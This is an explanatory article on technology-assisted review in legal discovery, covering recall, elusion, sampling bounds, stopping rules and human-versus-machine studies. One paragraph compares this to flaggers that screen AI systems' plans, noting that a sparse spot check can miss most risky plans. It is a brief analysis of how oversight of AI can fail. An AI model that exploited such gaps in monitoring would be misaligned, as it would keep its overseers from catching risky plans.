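# Technology-assisted review in legal discovery, and estimating what it missed

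## Legal discovery and how machine-ranked review works

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is a method of searching a large body of documents for a lawsuit. Software ranks or labels every document, and lawyers read only those it marks as likely to be relevant. The rest, often most of the collection, go unread, and they nearly always include some documents that the other side had a right to see. US courts have accepted TAR since 2012, and lawyers and researchers have argued ever since about how many such documents it misses and how to estimate that number without reading all the unread documents.

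The stage of the lawsuit in question is discovery, in which each side must search its own files and hand over what the other has asked for. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, describe the exchange for computer scientists who have never seen one. The requesting party sends written requests: for instance, all communications about the safety of a certain brake part. The producing party must then look for everything that falls within the request, and lawyers call such a document responsive. Under the US federal rules a responsive document need not be important. A dull note about the date of a brake test qualifies as surely as an admission that the part fails. (England and Wales have traditionally used a narrower test, under which a party hands over what it relies on and what helps or harms either side's case.)

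The arrangement is lopsided because the requesting party writes its requests without having seen the files, while the producing party does the searching and may well prefer that some files stay unfound.

### What the rules require

Two provisions of Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern how thoroughly the producing party must search. The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reproduces both.

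Under Rule 26(g), an attorney must sign every response to a discovery request, certifying after "a reasonable inquiry" that it is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. If the certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction, which can include paying the other side's legal fees. The signer certifies that the initial disclosures each side makes without being asked are "complete and correct", but the rule does not use that phrase for responses to requests.

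Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to relevant, unprivileged matter that is "proportional to the needs of the case". The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's access to the information and their resources, the importance of the discovery to the issues, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A dispute over one unpaid invoice will not justify as extensive a search as a national antitrust case.

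More than 50 practitioners drafted EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), which sum up the standard as "reasonableness, not perfection" and note that the federal rules do not specifically require statistical estimates of any kind. Producing parties rarely offered estimates before TAR. They began to do so because the software was new and judges wanted reassurance, and the guidelines predicted that the need would fade as courts grew used to TAR. It has not faded so far. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) lists disputes from 2024 and 2025 over how a party should validate its review and how much of the result it must disclose. Three of its five authors work at Relativity, which sells review software.

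### One email's route to the other side

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the brake part wrote to a colleague, "Front ones squealing again, say nothing to Dave yet." The email is responsive, but it could be dropped at any of several steps before the requesting party reads it.

The producing party's lawyers begin collection by choosing custodians (the people whose accounts they will search), a date range and the file types to include. If the engineer is not on the list, the email is never collected. Oard and Webber note that parties usually make these choices before searching anything, with little formal evaluation of what they leave out. Software then removes exact duplicates, which can be most of the material. Duplicates made up 63% of the messages in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron that researchers use for testing. The team also sets aside audio, video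 and other files with too little text for the software to analyse, and reviews them by another route if necessary.

Next, many parties apply search terms and keep only the documents that contain them. The engineer's email does not contain the word "brake", so a careless list of terms would drop it. Lawyers are poor judges of how much these searches miss. In a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, which Ahmadia and colleagues recount, experienced practitioners believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they had found about 20%.

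The remaining documents go to review, where people or software decide whether each one is responsive. A further check, usually by more expensive lawyers, looks for privileged documents, such as confidential communications between a client and its attorney or an attorney's preparations for the case. The party may withhold these but must describe them, normally in a log, so that the other side can contest the claim. Since December 1, 2025, Rule 26 has required the parties' discovery plan to cover when and how they will draw up this log (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025*, 2025). A party that accidentally hands over a privileged document can ask for it back. The remaining responsive documents go to the other side, a step called production.

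Each step can lose responsive documents, and the losses compound. If collection and search terms keep 80% of the responsive documents and the review finds 80% of those, the party has found 64% of all responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, complain that parties too often measure only the review and treat the earlier culling as flawless. They want parties to measure the whole process.

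Parties cull and rank documents because reading them is slow. Oard and Webber cite a 2006 research exercise in which reviewers averaged about 25 documents an hour. At that speed, reviewing a million documents would take 40,000 hours. A 2012 RAND Corporation report, quoted in the EDRM/Duke Law guidelines, found that review accounts for 73% of the cost of discovery.

### Three kinds of machine-assisted review

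The earliest commercial form, now known as TAR 1.0, trains a model once and then sets a cutoff for dividing the documents. A lawyer who knows the case reads a set of training documents and codes each one as responsive or not. The software identifies which words and other features tend to go with each code and predicts a code for every unread document. A lawyer also codes a control set, a random sample kept out of the training, and the team compares the model's predictions with the lawyer's decisions on it. If the match is poor, the lawyer codes more training documents and the cycle repeats. Either the lawyer or the software picks the additional documents, and the software typically picks those whose codes it predicts with the least certainty.

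Training ends when another round no longer improves the match. The model then gives every document a final score, and the team picks a cutoff. People usually read the documents above the cutoff, and the rest form the unreviewed set, which lawyers also call the null set or discard set.

The EDRM/Duke Law guidelines explain that a review can still find enough of the responsive documents with a badly trained model, because the team can keep lowering the cutoff until it reaches its target share. Bad training raises the cost of the review, since people must read many more irrelevant documents to reach that target. This reasoning holds only if the control set gives a fair estimate of the share found so far. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a team that keeps consulting its control set to decide whether to train further can no longer treat it as an unbiased test, and that the usual remedy is to draw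 a fresh sample at the end.

Continuous active learning (CAL), or TAR 2.0, removes the separate training stage. Grossman and Cormack developed the method and advocate it, so their account of it is not independent. Reviewers start with one or more responsive documents, which they can find with an ordinary search engine. Starting from a random sample is slow, because if one document in a thousand is responsive, a reviewer has to read a thousand on average to find one. The software ranks the whole collection by similarity to the examples and gives reviewers the highest-ranked unread documents. After they code a batch, the software retrains on their decisions, ranks the collection again, and sends the next batch. Most documents in the early batches are responsive, and the proportion falls as the review continues.

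It is hard to know when to stop reviewing. Grossman and Cormack offer a simple rule: stop once the documents coded not responsive outnumber those coded responsive by more than 1,000. The EDRM/Duke Law guidelines mention other signals, such as finding as many responsive documents as an initial sample led the team to expect. A declining yield shows only that the model has run out of documents it can recognise. It may have missed the engineer's email about squealing because the email didn't resemble anything reviewers had coded responsive. For this reason, Ahmadia and colleagues advise teams to sample the low-ranked documents from time to time, and some products mix randomly chosen documents into the queue.

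When a CAL review stops, the collection falls into three groups: documents people read and coded responsive, documents they read and coded not responsive, and documents nobody read.

In generative AI review, a large language model replaces the trained classifier, so nobody codes thousands of training examples. Instead, a lawyer who knows the case writes a prompt describing what counts as responsive, much like the protocol a firm would give contract reviewers. The model labels each document and can generate an explanation for the label. In the procedure Ahmadia and colleagues describe, the lawyer first tries the prompt on a small, varied sample, studies the disagreements with the model's labels and rewrites the prompt. Qualified reviewers then code a random sample of the collection without seeing the model's labels, and the team compares the two sets of labels. Ahmadia and colleagues write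 that about 1,000 documents are typically enough for this sample, provided that responsive documents are not too scarce. If the comparison is satisfactory, the model labels the whole collection; if not, the lawyer revises the prompt again. The person who writes the prompt should not see the contents of any control set, because a prompt tuned to those documents could make the model look more accurate than it is.

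This method follows the structure of TAR 1.0 but uses instructions instead of training documents. It appeals to parties because they learn roughly how well it works before paying for the full run. The result applies only to the prompt, model and collection tested, so changing any of them may require a new test. Ahmadia and colleagues also caution that the model's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at a label and can make reviewers too trusting. They recommend taking another random sample at the end of most reviews, because collections grow during a case and lawyers override some of the labels.

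### Recall, precision, richness and elusion

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 documents, 500 are responsive. Reviewers using CAL read 1,000 documents and find 400 of the 500. This example assumes for now that the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Group | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and coded responsive | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Read and coded not responsive | 0 | 600 | 600 |
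| Never read | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Whole collection | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Richness, or prevalence, is the share of the whole collection that is responsive. If 500 of 10,000 files are responsive, richness is 5%. It does not depend on how well anyone searched the files.

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found. Here it is 400 of 500, or 80%.

Precision is the share of documents marked responsive that truly are. In this example, the software marked 1,000 documents as responsive for people to read, and 400 of them were, so precision is 40%. The requesting party would never see the other 600, because people removed them before production. Low precision at this stage makes the producing party spend more time on review.

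Elusion is the share of the unreviewed set that is in fact responsive: 100 of 9,000, or 1.1%.

Under Grossman and Cormack's stopping rule, this review could not have ended here. With 400 responsive documents found, the rule requires more than 1,400 documents coded not responsive, and the reviewers have coded only 600 that way.

If the reviewers make mistakes, recall can fall while elusion stays the same. Suppose they misread 50 of the 400 responsive documents and code them not responsive. Recall falls to 70%, since the review has now found 350 of 500. Elusion stays at 1.1%, because the 50 lost documents are in the group that people read, which elusion excludes.

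Elusion is the easiest of the four to check, since a party only has to read a random sample of the unreviewed set. But a small percentage should not reassure anyone by itself, as the next table shows. The collection in that table also has 10,000 documents, but only 100 are responsive. People read 100 documents and find 20 responsive ones.

| Group | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
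| Read and coded responsive | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Read and coded not responsive | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Never read | 80 | 9,820 | 9,900 |
| Whole collection | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Elusion is 80 of 9,900, or 0.8%, which is lower than in the first collection. Recall is 20%, so the review missed four of every five responsive documents.

The two measures have different denominators. Elusion divides the missed documents by everything unread, while recall depends on the missed documents as a share of everything responsive. One formula connects them:

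recall = 1 − (elusion × number of unread documents) ÷ number of responsive documents

This gives a recall of 1 − 100/500, or 80%, for the first collection and 1 − 80/100, or 20%, for the second. The unread piles are almost the same size, so nearly all of the difference in recall comes from richness. A party that read nothing in the second collection would have a recall of zero and an elusion of exactly 1%, the same as the richness. The review lowered elusion in that collection from 1% to 0.8%.

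A low elusion rate can also accompany low recall in a large collection. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents, 10% of them responsive, in which elusion is 5% but recall is 55%, so the review misses 45,000 responsive documents. They say people commonly mistake a 3% elusion rate for 97% recall.

Both tables rely on a full list of the responsive documents, which no party has in a real case. Parties instead estimate these numbers from random samples, and the margin of uncertainty can be wide when responsive documents are rare. Responsiveness is also a matter of judgment, so although recall is usually measured against one expert's decisions, known as the reference standard, another competent lawyer would decide some of them differently. Grossman and Cormack call recall and precision figures "essentially meaningless" without an account of how they were estimated.

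The same question comes up when software screens the plans of AI systems. A flagger, a model or rule that marks some plans for a person to review and lets the rest pass, also leaves a pile that nobody reads. If risky plans are rare, a spot check of that pile may find almost none even if the flagger missed most of them, just as elusion was 0.8% when recall was 20%.

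## Estimating recall from a random sample

The formula that connects recall to elusion needs the total number of responsive documents, so parties build that total from two parts: the responsive documents the review found, which they can count, and the ones it missed, which they estimate from an elusion sample. The formula then becomes:

recall = found ÷ (found + elusion × number of unread documents)

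Suppose reviewers read 100,000 documents, code 40,000 of them responsive, and leave 800,000 unread. A lawyer then reads a random sample of 1,500 unread documents and finds 15 responsive ones, so elusion is about 1%. At that rate, reviewers missed about 8,000 responsive documents, and estimated recall is 40,000 ÷ 48,000, or 83%.

Some teams instead estimate the total number of responsive documents from a random sample drawn before the review began, and divide the number found by that estimate. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, point out that this method can give a recall above 100%. If the collection above holds 48,000 responsive documents, an early sample of 400 would contain about 21 of them on average. If it contained 17, the team would estimate a total of 38,250 and a recall of 105%. The elusion-based formula cannot go above 100%, because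 every document found also counts toward the total.

### How far off the estimate could be

A different sample of 1,500 documents might have included 10 responsive ones, or 21. A confidence interval gives the range of elusion rates that fit the sample reasonably well. The usual one is the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, interval.

The interval comes from testing possible elusion rates against the 15 responsive documents found in the sample of 1,500. If true elusion were 2%, a sample of that size would contain 30 responsive documents on average, and it would contain 15 or fewer only about once in 500 tries, so 2% is too high to be plausible. Lower rates make a result of 15 or fewer more likely. At 1.64% it would happen 2.5% of the time, and that rate is the upper end of the interval. The lower end is 0.56%, the rate at which 15 or more would turn up 2.5% of the time.

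These rates correspond to about 13,100 and 4,500 missed documents. Recall is therefore somewhere between 75% and 90%, with a best estimate of 83%.

The 95% means that if many teams drew samples and calculated intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) explain in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that "exact" refers to the use of exact binomial probabilities, but that the intervals are often somewhat wider than they need to be. A requesting party mostly wants to know how low recall could be, so it may prefer a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on that side. In this example, the one-sided lower bound on recall is 76.5%.

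The interval for elusion extends only about half a percentage point either side of 1%, while the interval for recall is 15 points wide. Lawyers often confuse the two. Lilith Bat-Leah shows how much the difference can matter in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. In her example, a team leaves 100,000 documents unread and sets its software to a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error. The software picks a sample of 383 documents, and 5 are responsive. This implies that the review missed between 400 and 3,000 responsive documents. Recall would be between 91% and 99% if the review had found 30,000 responsive documents, but between 57% and 91% if it had found 4,000.

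The best-known version of the mistake involves samples of about 2,400 documents, the size a statistical calculator gives for a margin of ±2%. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, explain the problem with an imaginary survey. Suppose 2% of Canada's 38 million people, or 760,000, believe the earth is flat. A margin of ±2% of all Canadians is ±760,000 people, as large as the number being estimated. The actual margin is narrower, but nobody can calculate it until the answers are in. If 48 of 2,400 people said the earth was flat, the exact interval would run from about 562,000 to 1,007,000. Getting within 2% of the true number of flat-earthers would take a sample of about 518,000.

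Bat-Leah recommends working backwards from the recall a party wants to demonstrate. If the review found 4,000 responsive documents and the target is 75%, it can have missed at most 1,333, which is 1.33% of the 100,000 unread documents. If the team expects elusion of about 0.65%, it needs to sample 1,078 of the unread documents and find no more than 7 responsive ones. This is a much better way to choose a sample size than picking a margin of error, but a team whose true elusion was exactly 0.65% would still find more than 7 about 40% of the time and fail the test.

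### What a clean sample proves

Sometimes the elusion sample contains no responsive documents. The formula then gives a recall of 100%, which is almost never true.

If a share *p* of the unread documents is responsive, one random document has a 1 − *p* chance of not being responsive, and a random sample of *n* documents has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing no responsive ones. When a sample contains none, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For 300 documents the bound is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. For any reasonably large sample the bound is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It is about 2% for a sample of 150 with no responsive documents and 0.2% for a sample of 1,500.

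Some published bounds are slightly higher than the rule of three gives. Grossman and Cormack write that when a sample of 1,600 contains no relevant documents, up to 0.23% of the documents it was drawn from could still be relevant, compared with 0.19% under the rule of three. They use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and has an upper bound of about 3.7/*n*. Either convention is fine if the party says which one it used.

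The lower bound on recall from a clean sample depends on how many responsive documents the review found. If at most 0.2% of 800,000 unread documents are responsive, the review missed at most 1,600. Recall is then at least 96% if the review found 40,000 responsive documents, but the lower bound is only 20% if it found 400.

Webber (2012) warned in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that reporting the best estimate without an interval also rewards parties for sampling less. In his example, a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves 100,000 unread, of which 3,000 are relevant, so true recall is 25%. When an evaluator samples 100 documents from each group, the estimate of recall averages 31% over many repetitions.

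The estimate is too high on average because an undercount of relevant documents raises it more than an equal overcount lowers it. The sample of 100 unread documents should contain 3 relevant ones. If it contains 1, estimated recall doubles to about 50%, but if it contains 5, the estimate falls only to about 17%. Roughly one sample in 21 contains no relevant documents, which gives an estimate of 100%.

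Now suppose the evaluator samples only 20 of the unread documents instead of 100. More than half of such samples would contain nothing relevant, so the evaluator would most likely report perfect recall. Using an upper bound on the rate of relevant documents among the unread ones removes this advantage of a small sample. If none of the 20 is relevant, the upper bound is about 14%, which would put recall as low as 7%.

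### Why rare documents are expensive to estimate

The earlier collection with only 100 responsive documents showed that elusion barely changes with recall when richness is low. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on which of a language model's answers people should check for errors, contains a version of the same formula that shows how small the change is. In the terms of document review, it reads:

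elusion = richness × (1 − recall) ÷ share of the collection left unread

In a collection with 1% richness where 90% of the documents are left unread, elusion is 0.67% at 40% recall and 0.22% at 80% recall. The difference in elusion between a poor review and a decent one is therefore less than half a percentage point. A sample of 400 unread documents would contain about three responsive documents after the poor review and about one after the decent review, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

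A party could instead sample the whole collection, have an expert code the sample, and see what share of its responsive documents the review had found. Only the responsive documents in the sample help to estimate recall. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that a margin of ±5% on recall therefore requires 385 responsive documents, although practitioners often say that 385 documents of any kind are enough. To get that many, the party would have to read about 3,850 documents at 10% richness and about 38,500 at 1%. At 25 documents an hour, reading 38,500 documents would take more than 1,500 hours.

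In a hypothetical case from the same article, 25% of a million documents are responsive, and a sample of 1,600 contains 400 responsive documents. The review had found 350 of them, so estimated recall is 87.5%, plus or minus 3.3 percentage points. If only 1% of the documents were responsive, a sample of 1,600 would contain about 16 responsive documents. If the review had found 14 of those, the estimate would still be 87.5%, but the exact interval would run from 62% to 98%.

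Ahmadia and colleagues also describe a low-richness case with an elusion sample. A collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 responsive ones, and the review classifies 8,500 documents as responsive. A sample of 1,500 from the remaining 491,500 contains 10 responsive documents. The estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The authors do not fault the sample size, since 1,500 documents is a lot to read. They recommend either paying for a larger sample or reporting the wide interval.

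It is natural to hope for a cleverer method. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove two results that limit what any method can do.

To estimate what the software missed, a party has to read some of the documents the software did not select. Reading more of the selected documents cannot put any useful limit on what was missed. If two collections had identical selected documents, but none of the unselected documents were responsive in one collection and all of them were in the other, a reviewer who read only the selected documents would see no difference.

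To show with 95% confidence that a review missed fewer than *m* responsive documents, a party must read a random sample of about 3 × (number unread) ÷ *m* unread documents and find no responsive ones. With 800,000 unread documents, ruling out 8,000 missed ones takes a sample of about 300. Ruling out 800 takes 3,000, and ruling out 80 takes 30,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no other procedure can do much better, even one that chooses each document based on those already read. If someone hid *m* responsive documents at random among the unread ones, an auditor who read too few would probably find none of them, see the same results as in a perfect review, and wrongly pass it. For a procedure that is wrong at most 5% of the time and nearly always passes a perfect review, the minimum is a little under a third of the number given by the formula.

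This limit applies to guarantees that hold wherever the missed documents are. If the software ranks well, most of them may be just below the cutoff, and an auditor would find them faster by reading there. But a guarantee based on that reading would depend on the ranking being good, which is what the audit is meant to check.

### Sampling what people have already read

The elusion-based formula treats the number of responsive documents found as exact because it assumes that reviewers made no coding errors. In the opening example, they coded 40,000 documents responsive and 60,000 not responsive. An elusion sample cannot test those decisions, as the example of the 50 misread documents showed.

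The remedy is to sample separately from three groups, or strata: the documents reviewers coded responsive, those they coded not responsive, and those they never read. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, gives a hypothetical example with 5 million documents, using the sample sizes from a 2018 court order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust case.

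| Group | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and coded responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and coded not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Whole collection | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

The estimated number of responsive documents in each layer is the responsive share of its sample multiplied by the size of the layer. For example, if 200 of 500 sampled documents are responsive, the share is 40%, and 40% of a layer of 750,000 documents is 300,000.

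With only the elusion sample, the party would calculate 250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000) and report a recall of 76%. With all three layers, recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

(Forrest's own table gives the totals in the last row as 640 and 530,000, although the figures above them add up to 690 and 605,000, and his text uses 605,000. Both printed totals would be right if the second sample had contained 150 responsive documents instead of 200, so he may have changed that figure and forgotten the totals. With 150, recall would be 42%.)

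Sampling error does not explain the gap between the 76% and 37% estimates. The 95% interval from the elusion sample alone runs from about 70% to 81%. Combining the least favourable ends of the three layers' intervals, and then the most favourable ends, gives a cautious range of 33% to 42% for the layered estimate, so the two ranges do not overlap. A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for reviewers' mistakes in documents that were never sampled. A larger elusion sample would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong estimate.

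The hypothetical is harsh, since 40% of the documents that reviewers rejected were responsive. Grossman and Cormack suggest that 10% is plausible. At that rate, the rejected documents would include 75,000 responsive ones and recall would be 59%, still 17 points below the figure from the elusion sample. The gap remains large because reviewers rejected 750,000 documents, so even a modest error rate means they missed many responsive ones.

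Grossman and Cormack propose similar layers with smaller samples: 400 documents coded responsive, 400 coded not responsive and 1,600 never read. The unread layer gets the largest sample because responsive documents are rarest there. They also want the samples shuffled together and coded by an expert who cannot see which layer a document came from or how anyone coded it before. An expert who knows that a whole batch has already been rejected may be inclined to reject it again.

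Ahmadia and colleagues think layers are usually unnecessary and prefer one simple random sample of the whole collection. This sample also includes documents people have read, so it reveals the same mistakes. The choice depends mostly on richness. A simple sample is easy to explain and accurate enough at 25% richness, but at 1% most of it would be unread, irrelevant documents, and layers put more of the reading where it helps.

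Webber found that the method then in use for putting an interval on a layered estimate of recall, which assumes that such estimates follow a bell curve, often gave intervals that missed the true value too frequently. He recommended a simulation instead. For each layer, a computer draws a plausible number of responsive documents given the sample, then calculates recall from those numbers. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. These intervals contain the true value at the intended rate on average, but this is not guaranteed for every collection. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a simpler and more cautious method, a guaranteed lower bound that combines the lowest plausible number of responsive documents found with the highest plausible number missed.

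Both methods depend on the expert judging the sampled documents correctly, and small errors can change the estimate a lot when almost nothing in the pile is responsive. In the opening example, suppose the lawyer wrongly marks one in every 100 non-responsive documents as responsive. The sample of 1,500 would then contain about 30 documents marked responsive instead of 15, and estimated recall would fall from 83% to 71%. If the lawyer instead overlooked 5 of the 15 responsive documents, recall would appear to be 88%.

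### A guarantee from 14 documents

Lewis and colleagues certify a CAL review differently. Before the review starts, an expert reads randomly chosen documents until finding 14 responsive ones. The team sets these aside as a test, without giving the software their labels. The review then runs as usual until all 14 have come up for reading.

If a team stops reviewing only once it has found all 14 randomly chosen responsive documents, it can be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%. When the review reaches exactly 80% recall, each of the 14 has an 80% chance of having been found, so the chance that all 14 have been found is 0.8^14, or about 0.044. The team therefore has less than a 5% chance of having already stopped. Otherwise, at least one of the 14 is still missing and the review continues past 80%.

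Thirteen documents would not be quite enough, since 0.8 to the 13th power is 0.055. The same calculation gives the number needed for other targets: 9 documents for 70% recall, 29 for 90% and 59 for 95%. Grossman and Cormack had earlier proposed a rule with 10 documents and a target of 70%. Lewis and colleagues showed that this rule was valid but stricter than necessary, because 10 documents are enough for 74%.

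This is the rule of three applied to the responsive documents alone. None of the 14 is missing, so the share that the review missed is at most about 3/14, or 21%. (The exact figure is 19%, because the approximation is rough for such small samples.)

The team can check as often as it likes whether it has found all 14 documents without weakening the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on where in the review the last one appears. Other common checks become less reliable when teams repeat them until they pass.

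The rule requires only 14 random responsive documents, but finding them may take a lot of reading. At 5% richness, it takes about 280 documents. One topic in the tests by Lewis and colleagues had a richness of 0.24%, or about one responsive document in 410, so finding 14 would take about 5,750.

A sample this small also tends to keep the review going for too long. The last of 14 random test documents comes up, on average, when recall has reached about 93%, and the final stretch of a review is the most expensive because responsive documents are so sparse by then. Larger samples let the team stop with some test documents still missing. With 30 test documents, it can stop after 28 have come up, and with 457 it can stop after 380, when average recall is about 83%. Larger samples also protect against coding mistakes. If the expert wrongly codes one of the 14 as responsive, the software may rank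 it near the bottom, and the review could go on almost to the end of the collection.

Under this rule, a document counts as found once it reaches a reviewer, whatever the reviewer then does with it. A reviewer might read the engineer's email about squealing, not realise that it is about brakes, and code it not responsive. The certificate would still be valid, because it covers only how well the software selected documents for review.

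### Recall across several stages

Because losses compound from stage to stage, recall for the whole process, called end-to-end recall, can be far lower than recall at any one stage. In Forrest's example, search terms keep 50% of the responsive documents, and TAR finds 70% of those. Out of 100,000 responsive documents, 50,000 contain the search terms and TAR finds 35,000, so end-to-end recall is 35%, although the party could truthfully report 70% recall for its TAR review.

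Grossman and Cormack calculate that if search terms, TAR and human review are applied in sequence, each with a recall of 70%, the process finds 34% of the responsive documents. At 85% each, it finds 61%. If the party skips the search terms and runs TAR on everything, the two remaining stages at 85% find 72%, so they advise against using search terms before TAR unless cost or technical limits make it necessary.

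Multiplying the recall figures for each stage gives the exact overall recall if each figure is the share of responsive documents reaching that stage that it keeps. If a figure comes from elsewhere, such as a reviewer's average on past cases, the product is only a rough guess. The documents that get through search terms and TAR may be more obvious than a typical batch, and reviewers might do better on them.

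A party can avoid the multiplication by sampling the documents that the search terms removed, as well as the three layers above. Grossman and Cormack suggest sampling 1,600 of the removed documents. Suppose the search terms in Forrest's example had removed 2 million documents, including the 50,000 responsive ones. One in 40 of the removed documents would be responsive, so a sample of 1,600 would contain about 40 responsive documents. An elusion sample from the TAR stage would contain none of the 50,000, because the search terms had removed them before that stage.

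## Controlled comparisons of human and machine review

A sample can show that a machine-ranked review found 75% of the responsive documents, but whether that is a good result depends on what people would have found by reading everything. Lawyers long assumed that they would find nearly all the responsive documents that way. Researchers have been testing that assumption, and lawyers' confidence in keyword searches, since 1985.

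### Keyword searches and the Verizon re-review

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested keyword search on an IBM system holding just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, from the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers and two paralegals took part, and the searches covered 51 requests. For each request, the searchers reworded their queries until they were satisfied. They thought they had found three quarters of the relevant documents but had found a fifth. On average, 79% of what they retrieved was relevant. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, adds that the estimates came from statistical samples, which the evaluators judged blind.

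Salton (1986), a pioneer of automatic text retrieval, objected that the searchers could have found more relevant documents, along with more irrelevant ones, by broadening their queries or using the system's ranking features. Blair and Maron thought the searchers could not have done much better even if they had known how much they were missing. Ranking has since improved so much that the searchers' low recall is weak evidence about current software. But searchers were still overconfident in a 2009 experiment that Grossman and Cormack cite, in which most subjects thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents and average recall was 7%.

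The 1985 experiment could not show how well people do when they read everything, because nobody in it read the whole collection. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) came closer. It used documents that 225 attorneys had reviewed for a Justice Department request about the merger of Verizon and MCI. Two new teams of professional reviewers coded a random sample of 5,000 of these documents, and two vendors classified the documents with their software.

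The table gives each group's scores against two reference standards. The first is the original production. The second consists of the decisions on which the two new teams agreed, plus Oot's decisions on the 1,487 documents on which they disagreed. Oot was both an author and a senior Verizon litigator.

| Reviewer | Recall, original production | Precision, original production | Recall, after Oot's decisions | Precision, after Oot's decisions |
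|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (people) | 49% | 20% | 77% | 61% |
| Team B (people) | 53% | 18% | 84% | 56% |
| Vendor C (software) | 46% | 27% | – | – |
| Vendor D (software) | 53% | 30% | – | – |

The vendors have no scores in the last two columns because one of them had used Oot's decisions to build its classifications. Roitblat and colleagues concluded that software was no less accurate than a team of reviewers. Roitblat's company, OrcaTec, worked in e-discovery.

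Grossman and Cormack, who calculated the last two columns, considered the result inconclusive in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011). The software's advantage in precision was about ten points, while changing the reference standard moved the human teams' precision by about forty points and raised their recall by about thirty, although their decisions stayed the same.

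### The TREC Legal Track

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs each year, gives research groups the same search problems and compares their results. Its Legal Track began in 2006. In 2009 the organisers used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, a mock complaint and seven mock requests. Eleven teams took part, and each could use any mix of people and software.

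A volunteer senior lawyer, called the topic authority, oversaw each request, answered the teams' questions about what counted as relevant, and wrote guidelines for the reviewers. The reviewers, who were law students for some requests and professional document reviewers for others, coded a stratified sample of about 7,000 documents. Teams could appeal any decision to the topic authority, whose ruling was final.

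The organisers needed the reviewers' decisions to score the teams. Grossman and Cormack realised that the same decisions, before any appeals, showed how well a manual review of the whole collection would have performed. They scored these decisions and the submissions of two teams, the University of Waterloo and the company H5, against the final standard.

| Request | Team | Team's recall | Team's precision | Reviewers' recall | Reviewers' precision |
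|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Waterloo | 78% | 91% | 76% | 5% |
| FAS 140 transactions | Waterloo | 67% | 88% | 80% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 87% | 69% | 25% | 13% |
| Destroying documents | H5 | 76% | 84% | 37% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 76% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Average | | 77% | 85% | 59% | 32% |

The teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection for each request. Waterloo spent about 118 hours on its four requests, or 30 hours each.

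In this article, the difference in average precision between machine and human review was far too large to be chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. The teams using technology-assisted review had much better recall on two of the five requests, and there was no significant difference on the other three. The article therefore doesn't quite prove that machines find more than people, though lawyers often cite it as proof.

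The reviewers' low precision also probably makes their work look worse than it was. Judging from Waterloo's results, only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were responsive to the prepay request. If reviewers wrongly marked a little over 4% of the rest as responsive, they would have produced some 36,000 false positives, enough to lower precision to 5%. A second check before production would remove many of those.

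Cormack was a member of the Waterloo team. He and Grossman both helped coordinate the track, as did Bruce Hedin of H5, according to Grossman, Hedin and Oard's overview of the 2010 track. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they chose two of the eleven teams because these were the most likely to make the case for TAR. They corrected for this by multiplying their p-values by eleven, and the precision result remained significant by a wide margin. The choice still limits the conclusion to what two expert teams could do.

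The appeals are harder to correct for. Teams had an incentive to challenge decisions that hurt their scores, but nobody filed appeals on the reviewers' behalf. The teams had also been able to question the lawyer who decided the appeals. But Grossman and Cormack point out that the reviewers had more detailed written guidance, and that their sample contained a higher share of responsive documents than the whole collection did, which probably made them more attentive.

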